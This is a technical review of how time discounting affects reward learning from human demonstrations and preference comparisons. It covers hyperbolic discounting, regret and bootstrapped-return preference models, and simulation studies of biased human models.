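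To turn these types into behavioural models, Skalse and Abate define a Q function for each and put it into the Boltzmann formula. The naive Q of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best later plan. The resolute Q is similar but always discounts from the start, so it depends on the time as well as the state. The paper's formula for the resolute Q leaves the immediate reward at full weight, but that reward needs the weight d(t) too. Otherwise the resolute person would leave the gym and go home. Suppose a resolute person with k = 1 can choose, in some state, between 2 at once and 3 one step later. If they start in that state, they take the 2, since the 3 is worth only 1.5. If they arrive after two steps, the values are 2/3 and 3/4, so they wait.

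Ties complicate the sophisticated model. Someone with k = 1 who can choose a reward of 1 now or 2 on the next step is indifferent between them, but one step earlier they would have valued the options at 1/2 and 2/3. The value of reaching this choice therefore depends on how they will break the tie. Skalse and Abate assume that a sophisticated person splits ties evenly, which makes the Q function unique. They leave open which of the three models fits people best.

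### What behaviour can reveal

Skalse and Abate then ask how much an observer can learn from unlimited data if the observer already knows the discount function, the person's type, β and the transitions. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman had already developed an algorithm that infers preferences from the behaviour of hyperbolic discounters, but they did not characterise what an observer can determine from such behaviour.

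Under the naive and sophisticated models, behaviour determines the reward up to an adapted form of potential shaping. For any potential Φ, there is another reward whose Q function is lower by Φ(s) for every action in state s, so both rewards give the same choice probabilities. No other rewards produce the same behaviour.

Unlike under exponential discounting, there is no simple formula for the new reward, but an observer can calculate it by working backwards from the end of the task. For example, if we subtract 30 from the enjoyment of the naive person in the gym, leaving 0, the reward for exercising must become −1 to keep its Q at −1. At the start, the person would now plan to go home after buying, so the reward for buying must be 1 to keep its Q at 1.

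The original rewards for buying, exercising and enjoying were −1, −16 and 30, and the new ones are 1, −1 and 0. With either set, the naive person would buy 73% of the time and exercise 27% of the time. Without discounting, the best policy under the original rewards is to buy and exercise, which has a value of 13, while under the new ones it is to buy and go home. The best policies differ at every γ, so even a perfectly informed observer cannot determine which policy is best for an exponential planner.

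If the person is sophisticated, the same change to the enjoyment gives −1, −1 and 0. The observer can at least infer that buying is worth −1, because the person never buys expecting to exercise. But without discounting, staying at home is best under these rewards, so the observer still cannot tell whether the person would be better off exercising.

Two of Skalse and Abate's theorems state how general this is. Suppose the person discounts by d and an engineer wants to plan exponentially with γ:

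- **A worst-case environment.** Unless d(t) = γᵗ at every delay that can arise, there is some environment in which every reward has a counterpart that produces the same behaviour but has different optimal policies under γ.
- **Almost any environment.** Unless d(1) = γ, the same is true in every episodic environment where an action can affect which state comes next, other than the end of the task.

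An environment is episodic if every policy must end within some fixed number of steps. The theorems also cover switching to any other discount function, under the corresponding conditions.

When Skalse and Abate say that IRL cannot identify the correct optimal policy, they mean the policy that is optimal under a form of discounting the person does not use. Behaviour does determine what the same person would do in the same environment, because all the rewards consistent with that behaviour predict the same choices. Planning with a different γ causes a similar problem for an exponential discounter, but the engineer can avoid it by using the person's own γ. No single γ matches a hyperbolic discounter. At k = 1, for example, a γ of 0.5 gives the correct weight after one step but 1/4 instead of 1/3 after two, and it still does not settle whether the naive person should buy the membership.

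The theorems show only that the data cannot rule out a wrong reward, not that an algorithm will choose one. Someone who already knew that nobody enjoys paying for an unused gym membership could rule out the second set of rewards in the naive example. The theorems also assume that the observer has the correct discount function. Skalse and Abate leave errors in that function, such as a slightly wrong k, to future work.

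The second theorem also seems to claim too much about resolute people. Its proof adds a reward on entering a state and subtracts a larger one on leaving so that the two cancel, but for a resolute hyperbolic discounter they cancel only if the person enters at the very start. Suppose some resolute people begin as gym members while others have to buy a membership first. Exercising is worth −1 to the first group and 2 to the second. If x is the reward for exercising and y the reward for enjoying the benefits, then x + y/2 = −1 and x/2 + y/3 = 2. The only solution is the true one, x = −16 and y = 30. The purchase must then be worth −1, and the observer can work out the best policy at any γ. Seeing how a person's choices change with time can therefore reveal more about a resolute hyperbolic discounter than about an exponential one. Skalse and Abate say that they have no exact account of what resolute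 behaviour determines, because the reward cannot depend on time as a resolute person's choices do.

Most of the results require episodic tasks because hyperbolic weights fall so slowly. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, so a reward of 1 per step for ever would have infinite value, and a person could not compare two policies that both earned it. Working backwards also requires a last step to start from. Sophisticated policies also exist for tasks that are sure to end eventually but have no fixed limit, though people following them may have to act at random. Skalse and Abate give an example of this in which someone can either set off towards a reward of 100 that arrives after 29 steps, or take a treat of 1 that nearly always brings them back to the same choice. If they expect to set off next time, they do better to take the treat now (about 4.1 against 3.3). If they expect to take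 the treat every time, they do better to set off now (3.3 against 3.0).

Real habits rarely have a fixed last step. A modeller could still treat a year of gym visits as episodic by setting a final date and making each day a separate state. But the reward could then differ from day to day, so the observer would have many more unknowns to estimate.

### Which preference to serve

An observer who recovered the true rewards would still have to decide how to act on them. The naive person who has just bought a membership wants to go home, but a minute ago wanted to exercise. Without discounting, exercising is clearly worthwhile. A system acting for this person cannot satisfy all of these judgements.

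There is a good case for favouring the plan a person makes in advance over their later choices. People often try to protect such plans from their own later impulses. Strotz took his nine-month salary in twelve monthly payments even though this meant giving up interest, and he saw the same motive in people who join Christmas savings clubs that pay low returns. He argued that people are good judges of how to divide things between future dates, because no immediate pleasure distorts the comparison. For example, he thought that a man deciding in the 1950s was probably as well placed as anybody to weigh his own interests in 1960 against those in 1970. Strotz would therefore let people commit themselves, so long as the commitment began a couple of years later.

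The delay is essential to this argument, because a plan that starts immediately has the same bias towards the present as any other immediate choice. Strotz asks, for example, whether we should let a man sell himself into bondage for an immediate pleasure. Suppose that the benefits of exercise were worth 24 rather than 30. At the gym counter, the full plan would be worth −1 − 8 + 8 = −1, and the person would go home. One step earlier, they would have valued it at −1/2 − 16/3 + 24/4, or about 0.17, and planned to buy. An instruction to a machine to follow "the plan made in advance" must therefore specify how far in advance, because the plan can depend on it.

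The person at the gym can object that the earlier plan has no special authority, because they have to do the exercise and the person who planned it does not. Strotz also has some sympathy with this objection. He compares a person's selves at different times to brothers who each control an estate for a year, and says it is not rational to obey an old plan merely because it was once the best. On this view, a system that enforces yesterday's plan is taking one side in a dispute between two selves with equal standing.

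Defenders of the momentary choice can also deny that changing one's mind is a mistake. In *The Logical Consistency of Time Inconsistency*, Galperti and Strulovici (2013) argue that someone who is truly forward-looking cares about their overall well-being in every future period, which already includes how they will then feel about their own future, and that such a person must be time-inconsistent. In a simple version, today's well-being is today's reward plus 0.45 times tomorrow's well-being, 0.45² times the next day's, and so on. Tomorrow's reward then has a weight of 0.45. The reward two days away counts once through that day's well-being and again through tomorrow's, for a total of 2 × 0.45² = 0.405. The reward three days away has a weight of 0.3645. The weight falls by 55% over the first day and 10% over each day after that, although the person discounts well-being at a constant rate.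 This is a serious objection to treating every reversal as a weakness that a machine should correct. But it makes both preferences reasonable, so it doesn't show that the later one should win.

*Equivalent Representations of Non-Exponential Discounting Models* gives another reason for restraint by showing that a non-exponential discounter can be observationally equivalent to someone with time-consistent preferences. It argues that economists can use the time-consistent preferences to judge the person's welfare. By that standard, a public pension scheme with a negative rate of return could not make any such person better off, however impatient they seemed. Similarly, the naive person's behaviour in the gym example also fits a consistent person who likes owning a membership and dislikes exercise. But this argument assumes that the observer sees only choices. If the person says that they regret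 the purchase, or would pay someone to make them exercise, the consistent account becomes much less plausible.

The third option is not to discount at all. Strotz quotes the economist Jevons as saying that people of good sense discount the future only for uncertainty, and cites Ramsey's view that all dates should have equal weight. Philosophers who hold the related view of temporal neutrality say that the timing of a benefit or harm within someone's life does not by itself affect how much it matters. The appeal of this view is that a person assesses an outcome the same way whenever they consider it, without privileging an earlier or later self. Someone who holds this view can still have good reasons to prefer sooner rewards. Lattimore and Hutter note that a model of the environment can represent both the risks of delay and preferences about timing without a separate discount function.

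This standard need not be imposed on the person from outside. Skalse and Abate prove that if one policy is better than another without discounting in an episodic task, a hyperbolic discounter who plans far enough ahead will agree. An exponential discounter will also agree if γ is close enough to 1. From n steps away, the hyperbolic weights are 1/(1 + n), 1/(2 + n), 1/(3 + n) and so on. Their ratios approach 1 as n grows, so the hyperbolic discounter's advance plan comes to match the undiscounted judgement. When the options are close in value, the person may have to plan very far ahead. Someone with k = 1 prefers 30 to a 10 that arrives 20 steps earlier only if the 10 is more than 9 steps away. If the later reward is 11 instead of 30, the 10 must be more than 199 steps away. A bounded planner never agrees if the rewards are always beyond the cutoff.

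Strotz points out that equal weights become meaningless when someone must divide a limited stock among endless future generations. He also suspects that people who find all discounting irrational do so because of a strict upbringing. Someone may knowingly prefer an earlier pleasure and have no regrets, and a system that ignored this would replace their preference with its designer's. Strotz concludes that the ethical questions are unanswered and perhaps unanswerable.

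The available data can settle the matter by default. A learner can reproduce someone's momentary choices in the same environment from a record of those choices alone, but to serve the advance plan or the undiscounted judgement it needs the rewards themselves, which the naive person's behaviour in the gym does not determine. Asking the person beforehand how much they value tomorrow's exercise would help. If they valued it at 2 today and −1 when the time came, the observer would have the same two equations as for the resolute members, and could recover the −16 and the 30. The observer would still need to know the person's discount function, and the person would need to report the strength of their preference accurately.

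## Theory: comparisons between segments

Preference-based reinforcement learning has some of the same problems as learning from behaviour, even though it asks people for their judgements. The learner still has to assume how raters weigh the events inside a segment and whether they count what comes after it. Christiano and colleagues assumed that raters add up the rewards in each segment without discounting and ignore what follows, and most later work did the same.

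### Early and late events

Suppose a rater watches three-step segments and weights the steps 1, 0.5 and 0.25. Event X is worth 2 to the rater and always happens on the first step, while event Y is worth 4 and always happens on the third. The log-odds of choosing a segment with X over one in which nothing happens are 2 × 1 = 2, and the log-odds for a segment with Y are 4 × 0.25 = 1. A learner that assumes γ = 1 therefore infers a reward of 2 for X and 1 for Y.

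This reward fits the data perfectly. It predicts that the rater will choose X over Y 73% of the time, and will prefer a segment containing both events to an empty one with log-odds of 3. But if X and Y happened on the same step, the rater would choose Y about 88% of the time, while a policy trained on the learned reward would take X.

The error is this large only because each kind of event always happens at the same step. Suppose Y instead appears equally often on each of the three steps, always against an empty segment. The log-odds are then 4, 2 or 1, and the best-fitting single reward is about 1.85, still slightly below the 2 for X. If X is also spread evenly over the steps, its reward falls to about 1.07, and Y correctly ranks above X. When rewards are small, spreading events evenly multiplies every reward by the average weight, here 0.58, which does no more harm than a wrong temperature.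 Larger rewards shrink unevenly because choice probabilities level off near 100%, so Y's reward comes out at 1.7 times X's instead of 2 times.

Short clips taken from many points in a long recording come fairly close to this even spread. Comparing whole attempts at a task, as some earlier algorithms did, is riskier because preparation always comes before its results. If the rater discounts and the learner does not, the learned reward will understate late benefits relative to early effort, and the policy may pass up work that the rater thinks worthwhile.

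The size of the error also depends on how much the rater discounts. With weights of 1, 0.99 and 0.98, the learner would infer 3.92 for Y instead of 4. Skalse and Abate's worst case for demonstrations, where any error in γ can be disastrous, relies on rewards that behaviour cannot reveal, but comparisons by partial return reveal many of them. In the earlier example of a direct route and a detour, rewards of 0 and 2 for the two legs of the detour led to the same behaviour as rewards of 18 and −18, but a rater who compared single steps by their rewards would distinguish the two pairs.

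Varying the timing of events would also let a learner measure the discount. If the rater also saw X on the second and third steps, the log-odds would be 1 and 0.5, giving weights of 0.5 and 0.25. The learner could then work out that Y is worth 4. The same method would work for hyperbolic weights. It assumes that the rater's errors follow the Bradley–Terry formula, so that log-odds measure differences in value.

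### After the last frame

Summing the rewards in a clip with γ = 1 treats the rater as a planner whose horizon ends at the last frame. Knox and colleagues illustrate the problem with two clips of a car near a brick wall. In the first, the car starts out safe and speeds towards the wall, but the clip ends just before the crash. In the second, a crash is likely at the start, but the car escapes with a scrape. The first clip has the higher partial return because it ends before anything bad happens. Knox and colleagues suspect that most readers would prefer the second.

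Suppose a scrape has a reward of −1 and a crash has a reward of −10. The partial-return model predicts that a rater will choose the approaching car 73% of the time. A rater who counts the coming crash compares −10 with −1 and will almost always choose the escape. The learner cannot attribute this choice to a crash outside the clip, so it has to penalise the approach or reward the escape.

Truncation does no harm if raters ignore what happens next, because other clips will show the crash itself. Christiano and colleagues instructed their raters to do this, but their results suggest that the raters did not always manage it. In the racing game Enduro, a player scores by passing other cars, which a policy rarely manages by random exploration. Christiano and colleagues report that raters tended to reward any progress towards passing a car, and that the resulting policy beat one trained on the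 game's actual score. The raters' anticipation helped because it gave the policy something to learn from before it could pass any cars.

### What unlimited comparisons leave open

Knox and colleagues call a preference model identifiable if unlimited comparisons of all possible segments are enough to determine the optimal policies. The learner may choose both the reward and the discount factor, so every best-fitting pair must have the same optimal policies as the pair that generated the data. Knox and colleagues prove that the partial return model can fail to be identifiable in three situations.

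When segments last a single step, γ drops out of the formula. Comparisons might then establish that one outcome is worth 1 and another is worth 4, but not whether the 4 is worth a wait of three steps. The best-known applications to language models use single-step segments.

Episodes of varying length cause a different problem. Adding a constant to every reward doesn't change comparisons between equally long segments, because it raises their partial returns by the same amount. But it can change which policy is best if the policy can affect when the episode ends. In the grid world from Knox and colleagues' experiments, a delivery van gets 50 for reaching its destination and −1 for each ordinary step. Suppose the learned rewards are all 2 too high, so the van gets 52 for arriving and 1 for each ordinary step. When the van is next to its destination, delivering is worth 52, while driving around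 forever is worth 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 at γ = 0.9 and 100 at γ = 0.99. The van therefore delivers if its policy is planned with 0.9 but never does if it is planned with 0.99, although the true reward favours delivery at both.

Christiano and colleagues avoided this by removing variable-length episodes. A simulated robot that fell over received a penalty instead of ending its episode. They said they did this because the end of an episode reveals information about the task. They also shifted the learned rewards to average zero, since the comparisons did not determine their level. Knox and colleagues suspect that fixed-length episodes are widely used partly because partial return gives poor results without them.

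Partial return can also fail when raters never make mistakes. Knox and colleagues give the example of a choice between a safe action worth 0 and a gamble with equal chances of a prize or −10. The gamble is worth taking if the prize is more than 10. But a rater who always chooses the segment with the higher partial return will rank the prize first, the safe outcome second and the loss last, whether the prize is 9 or 11. Delay raises the same problem, because a ranking of two outcomes does not show how long the better one is worth waiting for. Mistakes can supply the missing information because people make more of them when two options are close in value, but Knox and colleagues call relying on mistakes of such a specific form an undesirable crutch.

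### Judging by regret

The regret model that Knox and colleagues propose also counts what follows a segment. If actions have certain outcomes, the regret of a segment of n steps is

V(s₀) − (R₀ + γR₁ + … + γⁿ⁻¹Rₙ₋₁ + γⁿV(sₙ))

V(s₀) is the best return available at the start. The expression in brackets is what the segment earned plus the best return still available at its end. When outcomes depend on chance, this formula would blame people for bad luck, so the general version adds up the shortfall in each decision:

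regret = Σ γᵗ[V(sₜ) − Q(sₜ, aₜ)]

The probability that a rater prefers segment A to B is the logistic function of B's regret minus A's.

In the car example without discounting, the approaching car starts in a state worth 0 and ends in one worth −10, so its regret is 10. The escaping car starts in a state worth −1, because the best possible outcome from there is a scrape. It earns −1 and ends in safety, so its regret is 0. Under the regret model, raters should almost always choose the escape. If γ is 0.5, the clips last two steps, and the crash comes on the next step, the approaching car's regret falls to 0.5² × 10 = 2.5, and raters choose the escape about 92% of the time. The rater's discount therefore affects how much an event after the clip counts under the regret model.

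Knox and colleagues prove that this model is identifiable even if the discount factor is unknown. Regret is zero when every action in the segment is optimal, and positive otherwise. So the optimal segments are those that no other segment beats, and together they include every optimal action in every state. The proof only requires raters to choose the segment with lower regret more often than not, so it also covers raters who never make mistakes.

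This guarantees the optimal policies, but not the reward or the discount factor. The advantage of an action, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), is zero for the best action in a state and negative for any other. A rater who judges single-step segments by regret compares only advantages. Potential shaping at the rater's own γ doesn't change advantages, so the rater's comparisons would be the same whether the detour's rewards were 0 and 2 or 18 and −18. Comparisons by regret therefore leave the same ambiguity as demonstrations, and a change in the environment or the planning discount can expose it in the same way.

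The model also requires raters to recognise optimal behaviour, which is harder when they have little expertise, and to prefer good decisions to lucky outcomes, such as a lottery win from a ticket that was not worth buying. Knox and colleagues think that people can judge by decisions or by outcomes, and that training or interface design can influence which they use. In their experiments, regret predicted people's choices better than partial return did.

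The regret model also assumes exponential discounting, because V uses a single γ. For someone whose preferences reverse, the best available action depends on when they judge it. In the earlier gym example, going home after buying the membership has a regret of 0 under the person's weights at that moment, but 2 under their weights before buying. A regret model for such a rater would need to specify which weights the rater uses.

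### Advantage mistaken for reward

*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) examines what happens when raters judge segments by regret but the learner assumes they judge by partial return. Without discounting, a segment's regret is the negative of the sum of its advantages. The learner fits values whose sum over each segment explains the raters' choices, so it learns the advantages and treats them as rewards.

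If the learner recovers the advantages exactly, this mistake does little harm. In the detour example, a rater with γ = 0.9 values the detour at 1.8 and the direct route at 1. The direct route has an advantage of −0.8, and both legs of the detour have an advantage of 0. A policy trained with these advantages as rewards takes the detour at any planning discount. Knox and colleagues prove this in general. If the highest reward in every state is 0, no future state is worth more than 0, so the best action is always the one with the highest immediate reward.

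The advantage is the true reward shaped with V as the potential. Shaping with a potential of 20 could make the policy take the wrong route when the planning discount changed, but shaping with V leaves every state with a value of 0. An engineer could therefore plan with an artificially low discount factor without changing which policies are optimal.

It also means that the engineer cannot correct for a rater's impatience. A rater with γ = 0.4 would value the detour at only 0.8, so its first leg would have an advantage of −0.2 and the direct route would have an advantage of 0. Even a policy planned with γ = 1 would then take the direct route. For raters who discount, the learner recovers the advantages exactly only if segments last one step. In longer segments, the discounted regret gives less weight to later mistakes, so a learner that uses an undiscounted sum can get the advantages wrong,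 as with X and Y.

The planning discount matters again when the learned advantages contain errors. Comparisons between equally long segments still do not determine the constant, so the highest learned advantage in a state may not be 0. Suppose that every learned advantage is 1 too low, and the van is five steps from its destination. Each step of the best route then has a learned advantage of −1 instead of 0. Another action would immediately end the episode in failure, and its learned advantage is −4 instead of −3. Without discounting, the learned advantages along the route sum to −5, so the policy takes the failing action. At γ = 0.8 they sum to only about −3.4, so the policy completes the delivery.

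If the learned advantages are too high, the policy may avoid finishing because it can collect positive reward each time it completes a loop. Knox and colleagues expect heavier discounting to weaken both biases, since less of the error accumulates. But planning with a low discount factor makes the error harder to see without correcting it, and may make the policy too short-sighted if the learner has recovered something closer to the true reward.

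Knox and colleagues tested their explanation in 90 small grid worlds with simulated raters. They compared policies that planned with the learned advantages as rewards with policies that took the action with the highest learned advantage at each step. The two kinds of policy performed differently in 75 of 1,080 runs. In 73 of those runs, the researchers could predict which policy would do better from whether the optimal policy should finish the task and whether the best available loop had a positive or negative total.

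Adding zero-reward steps after an episode ends moved the highest advantages closer to 0 but did not remove the bias. Knox and colleagues prefer taking the action with the highest advantage, which needs no planning and is unaffected by a constant error. Training a language model on one response at a time is similar because it is equivalent to planning with γ = 0.

That approach depends on raters judging by regret. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) gives an example with a good state and a bad state. Staying in the good state gives a small negative reward, say −0.1, moving to the bad state gives 0, and any action in the bad state gives −1. A rater who compares single steps by partial return prefers moving, because its immediate reward is higher. A learner that assumes this preference reflects advantage moves to the bad state, although staying is better at any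 γ above about 0.11.

### Raters who are wrong about the future

Even raters who consider the future may misunderstand the environment. In another of Marklund and Van Roy's examples, a rater wants a robot to quickly reach treasure on the right of a grid. The rater wrongly believes that the robot can leave through the left edge and reappear on the right, and therefore prefers to see it go left. A learner that interprets this choice as regret, and knows that the edge is solid, must infer that something on the left is valuable.

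Marklund and Van Roy suggest that people instead judge a segment by its bootstrapped return:

R₀ + R₁ + … + Rₙ₋₁ + V(sₙ)

V is the rater's own estimate of what will follow, accurate or not. The algorithm learns V and the reward function together, so the mistaken belief about the edge can appear as a high V on the left, while the reward reflects only the wish to reach the treasure.

Their alignment theorem has two assumptions. First, the rater's preferences between complete futures follow from some reward function in the limit as γ approaches 1. Second, the rater compares segments by imagining how each would continue, in a world where a segment's end does not affect how often each state occurs in the long run. Under these assumptions, if a reward function and a V together reproduce all the rater's comparisons, that reward function ranks complete futures as the rater does.

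Marklund and Van Roy tested the method on a five-by-five grid with two simulated raters who both wanted a robot to reach the top right corner. One believed that the robot could pass through the outer walls and reappear on the other side. The method recovered the same reward from both raters, with an error of about 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1 after roughly 15,000 comparisons. It learned more slowly when V was larger, and faster when both segments ended in the same state, because V then cancelled out.

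They also compare what happens when the learner makes the wrong assumption about raters. The table shows whether unlimited data would give a reward that matches the rater's preferences, according to Marklund and Van Roy:

| Rater judges by | Learner assumes partial return | Learner assumes regret | Learner assumes bootstrapped return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | Yes | No | Yes |
| Regret | Only if the rater's beliefs are correct | Only if the rater's beliefs are correct | Only if the rater's beliefs are correct |
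| Bootstrapped return | No | No | Yes |

Without discounting, which the table leaves out, bootstrapped return looks like the safest assumption because it includes partial return as the case where V is 0 everywhere. If all segments have the same length, the learned V can also absorb whatever discount the rater applies to events after the clip, because it doesn't have to match any particular forecast. But V can't be relied on to absorb a discount within the clip. If the segments with X and Y end in states with no further prospects, this model also infers 2 for X and 1 for Y. It is therefore best suited to clips too short for people to discount much within them.

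### When being halfway is enough

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows that the partial-return assumption can fail badly when raters judge by bootstrapped return. If the learned reward depends only on the state, and raters compare single moves from the same starting state, a learner with unlimited data recovers V plus a constant instead of the reward. The policy then gets a reward for being in a promising position, whether or not it ever uses that position.

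In their example, an agent starts in a waiting state with a reward of 0. Each attempt to leave has a small chance of moving it to a halfway state, where the reward is −1 per step. From there the agent can stay or move on to the goal, which gives a large reward and returns it to the waiting state. Suppose the goal gives a reward of 20 and the chance of leaving is 1 in 15. A full cycle then takes 17 steps on average and gives a total reward of 19, or about 1.12 per step.

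If we set V to 0 in the waiting state, we calculate that it is about 16.8 in the halfway state and 18.9 at the goal. A policy that treats these values as rewards can collect 16.8 per step by staying halfway, but only about 2.1 per step by repeating the cycle. It therefore stays halfway, where its true reward is −1 per step, the lowest average possible. Marklund and colleagues do not discount when they evaluate policies, but changing the planning discount would not help much because, by the same calculation, staying halfway remains the best policy under the learned reward at any γ above about 0.11.

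A much smaller error can be enough if the goal is harder to reach. Suppose leaving the waiting state takes 100 steps on average, and the learned reward is correct except that the halfway state gives 1 instead of −1. Under the learned reward, the cycle then earns about 0.21 per step, while staying in the halfway state earns 1 per step. Marklund and colleagues prove that mixing even a little of V into the reward leads to the worst outcome if the goal is valuable enough and the wait is long enough. Their theorem covers only this example, but they expect similar trouble wherever an agent can reach rewarding states only rarely and can linger in promising ones.

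The form of the learned reward explains why this result seems to contradict the finding that mistaking advantage for reward does little harm. When outcomes are certain and nobody discounts, bootstrapped return and regret differ only by the value of the starting state. If both segments start in the same state, that value cancels, and the two kinds of rater make the same choices. Knox and colleagues let the learned reward depend on the action, so it can penalise staying halfway, which has an advantage of about −2.1 in this example. A reward that depends only on the state must be the same whether the agent has just arrived or has been there for an hour.

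Christiano and colleagues used both forms. In their robotics experiments, the learned reward depended on the robot's observations and actions. In their Atari experiments, it depended only on the last four observations, although consecutive frames can show movement, which might help distinguish progress from waiting.

### Discounting in later work

In 2022, Knox and colleagues wrote that research on learning rewards from preferences lacked a rigorous treatment of discounting. Marklund and colleagues clarify how raters' expectations affect the learned reward, but set discounting aside by defining preferences in the limit as γ approaches 1. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) also studies what raters believe, and uses partial return and regret as example preference models.

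Researchers may still choose a planning discount for practical convenience. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) uses γ = 0.999 for the delivery task because a policy trained on a poorly learned reward might never finish, and its undiscounted return would then be minus infinity. This value is high enough to barely affect the returns of good policies, but low enough for the calculation to finish in a reasonable time. The choice is sensible for a task without discounting, but it does not help establish what discount a rater used.

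## Simulations in which the true reward is known

Researchers use simulations to find out how much harm a wrong discount does in ordinary tasks, which can't be determined from worst-case theorems. They choose a reward function, program a simulated person who pursues it with a known discount or bias, and give the resulting behaviour or comparisons to a learner that assumes something different. Because they know the true reward, they can measure how far the learned reward is from it.

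Real people would be hard to use for this. Chan, Critch and Dragan point out in *Human irrationality* (2021) that researchers can't choose a volunteer's biases, and that everyone has a mixture of them, including some that nobody has yet discovered. Researchers also can't look up a volunteer's true reward. They could ask, but they would have to assume which biases affect the answer, and might never notice if they were wrong.

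A simulation can isolate the effect of one bias, but it can't show that people have that bias or that they want anything like the reward the researcher chose. The results also depend on how the learned reward is scored. Some researchers measure the probability the learner gives to the true reward, some measure the distance between the learned and true rewards, and others measure how well a policy trained on the learned reward performs. Measuring performance requires a discount as well as a reward, so even a researcher who knows the true reward must decide whether to use the person's own discount or a more patient one.

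### When the learner ignores short-sightedness

Chan and colleagues simulated biased people by taking the rule an optimal planner uses to value each state and changing one part of it at a time. Five of the biases do not directly concern delay: random errors, overestimating one's control over events, optimism or pessimism, weighing losses differently from gains, and caring about the best moment of an experience instead of the total.

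The other three do concern delay. One simulated person has a γ below the true one. Another plans a fixed number of steps ahead and ignores everything later. The third discounts hyperbolically, using the rule

V(s) = maxₐ E[(R + V(s′)) / (1 + kV(s′))]

Under this rule, a single reward r after t steps is worth r/(1 + krt), so larger rewards lose value faster. Unlike with the hyperbolic discounting in the gym example, the choice between two rewards never reverses when both are delayed equally. At k = 1, the person takes 2 now over 3 on the next step, and still prefers the 2 when both rewards are ten steps further away (0.095 against 0.088). With the usual weights of 1/(1 + t), they would also take the 2 now, but from ten steps away they would prefer the 3. We can therefore learn little from the results for this simulated person about people who abandon their plans.

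The main test used 20 randomly generated environments, each with ten states and two actions. Three of the states gave a reward, each with four possible values, so there were 64 possible reward functions. The learner watched the person for 3, 15 or 30 steps and updated the probability of each reward function by Bayes' rule. The score was the log loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the learner's final probability for the true reward function. Lower scores are better, and a learner that gave all 64 functions equal probability would score 4.16.

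Chan and colleagues then had the learner assume that everyone was Boltzmann rational with β = 10. This made the log loss much worse than with the correct model, by far more than the log loss differed between correctly modelled biases. In some cases the learner would have done better to ignore the behaviour.

A learner that assumes the wrong discount factor can estimate a person's reward less accurately after observing their choice than before. Suppose a person can take a reward of 1 now or a different reward after three steps. The later reward is 2, but the learner's prior gives 0 and 2 equal probability. The person has a γ of 0.7, so they value the later reward at only 0.69 and take the 1. Under the learner's assumptions of γ = 0.99 and β = 10, a person offered a later reward of 2 would take the 1 less than once in 10,000 times. After this single choice, the learner therefore gives the true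 value a probability of about 0.00008. Its log loss is 9.4, compared with 0.69 if it had ignored the choice.

Log loss penalises this kind of confident error heavily, and it measures the accuracy of the learner's beliefs rather than the harm they cause. But such a mistake would also cause harm if the delay became shorter, as in the earlier case where the learner inferred a reward of 0.686 when the true reward was 4.

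The learner could avoid most of the damage with an imperfect model of the person. In many cases, it did much better than under the Boltzmann assumption when it assumed the right kind of bias but the wrong strength. It also did better when it confused the two forms of short-sightedness, treating someone who planned a few steps ahead as someone with a low γ, or the reverse.

This is consistent with Skalse and Abate's theorem about slight errors in the discount, because the theorem's proof relies on potential shaping. Here the learner chose among 64 rewards that were all zero in the same seven states, which rules out almost all shaping. The simulations suggest that an approximately correct discount is useful when someone has already narrowed down the possible rewards, as Skalse and Abate thought it might be.

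### When short-sightedness reveals more

Chan and colleagues also found that biased people can be easier to learn from than rational ones if the learner knows the bias. In the random environments, the learner inferred the reward better from a biased person than from a fully rational one for at least one strength of every bias except the one concerning gains and losses. Optimism gave the best results after 30 steps. The comparison favours the biases because it uses the best strength of each.

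A rational person may make the same choice whatever the reward is. Suppose someone can take 1 now or wait three steps for a reward of 2, 3 or 4, and an observer doesn't know which of the three it is. With γ = 0.99 the person always waits, so the observer learns nothing about the reward from their choice. With γ = 0.7 they wait for 3 or 4 but not for 2, so their choice narrows down the reward. Whether a lower γ makes choices more informative depends on the possible rewards, however. If the later reward were either 0.9 or 1.2, the choice would reveal which with γ = 0.99, but with γ = 0.7 the person would take the 1 either way.

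A driving simulation gave a similar result. A driver wanted to merge between two slower cars while keeping up speed, and the learner had to infer which of four weights the driver gave to speed. The driver planned 3, 5 or 7 steps ahead, and the learner was given this number. Chan and colleagues also tested a second algorithm that returns a single best-fitting reward. The table gives that reward's cosine similarity to the true reward, where 1 means they are the same apart from scale. It also gives the return from planning with the best-fitting reward, where 1 is the best possible return and 0 is the return from driving straight on at constant speed.

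| Steps planned ahead | Log loss over the four weights | Similarity of best-fitting reward | Return from planning with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.690 | 0.999 | 0.939 |
| 5 | 0.824 | 0.940 | 0.981 |
| 7 | 1.383 | 0.350 | 0.856 |

Guessing among four equally likely weights gives a log loss of 1.386, so the learner discovered almost nothing from the driver who planned furthest ahead. That driver always merged. The more short-sighted drivers merged when they gave speed a low weight and went off the road to overtake when they gave it a high one. The losses are almost exactly what we would expect if the learner could only use whether the driver merged or went off the road. A learner that could divide the weights into two pairs would score 0.693, and one that could only separate one weight from the other three would score 0.824.

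The results for the second algorithm are less convincing because Chan and colleagues started its search at the true reward, to keep it from getting stuck elsewhere, and tested it with only one of the four weights. The most accurate reward also did not produce the best driving, which is another reason not to rely on a single score.

Random errors can reveal information in the same way. Suppose one action is worth θ, a positive whole number, and the other is worth 0. A rational person always takes the first action, so their behaviour doesn't reveal the size of θ. A Boltzmann-rational person with β = 1 takes it 73% of the time if θ is 1 and 88% of the time if θ is 2. Chan and colleagues prove that this person's policy identifies θ exactly, however many values are possible. But the learner has to know β, and it needs a lot of data when θ is large. The person takes the other action about 12 times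 in 100,000 when θ is 9, and about 5 times when θ is 10.

Chan and colleagues suggest that people could even act short-sightedly on purpose when demonstrating a task to a robot. This would help only if the robot knew how short-sighted they were trying to be.

### How the error grows as the model gets worse

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, studied how error in a learned reward depends on error in the model of the person. Their learner chooses the reward that makes the demonstrations most likely. They measure error in the model by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average logarithm of the ratio between an action's true probability and its probability under the model. It is zero when the two probabilities always match. They measure error in the reward by the squared distance between the true and learned parameters.

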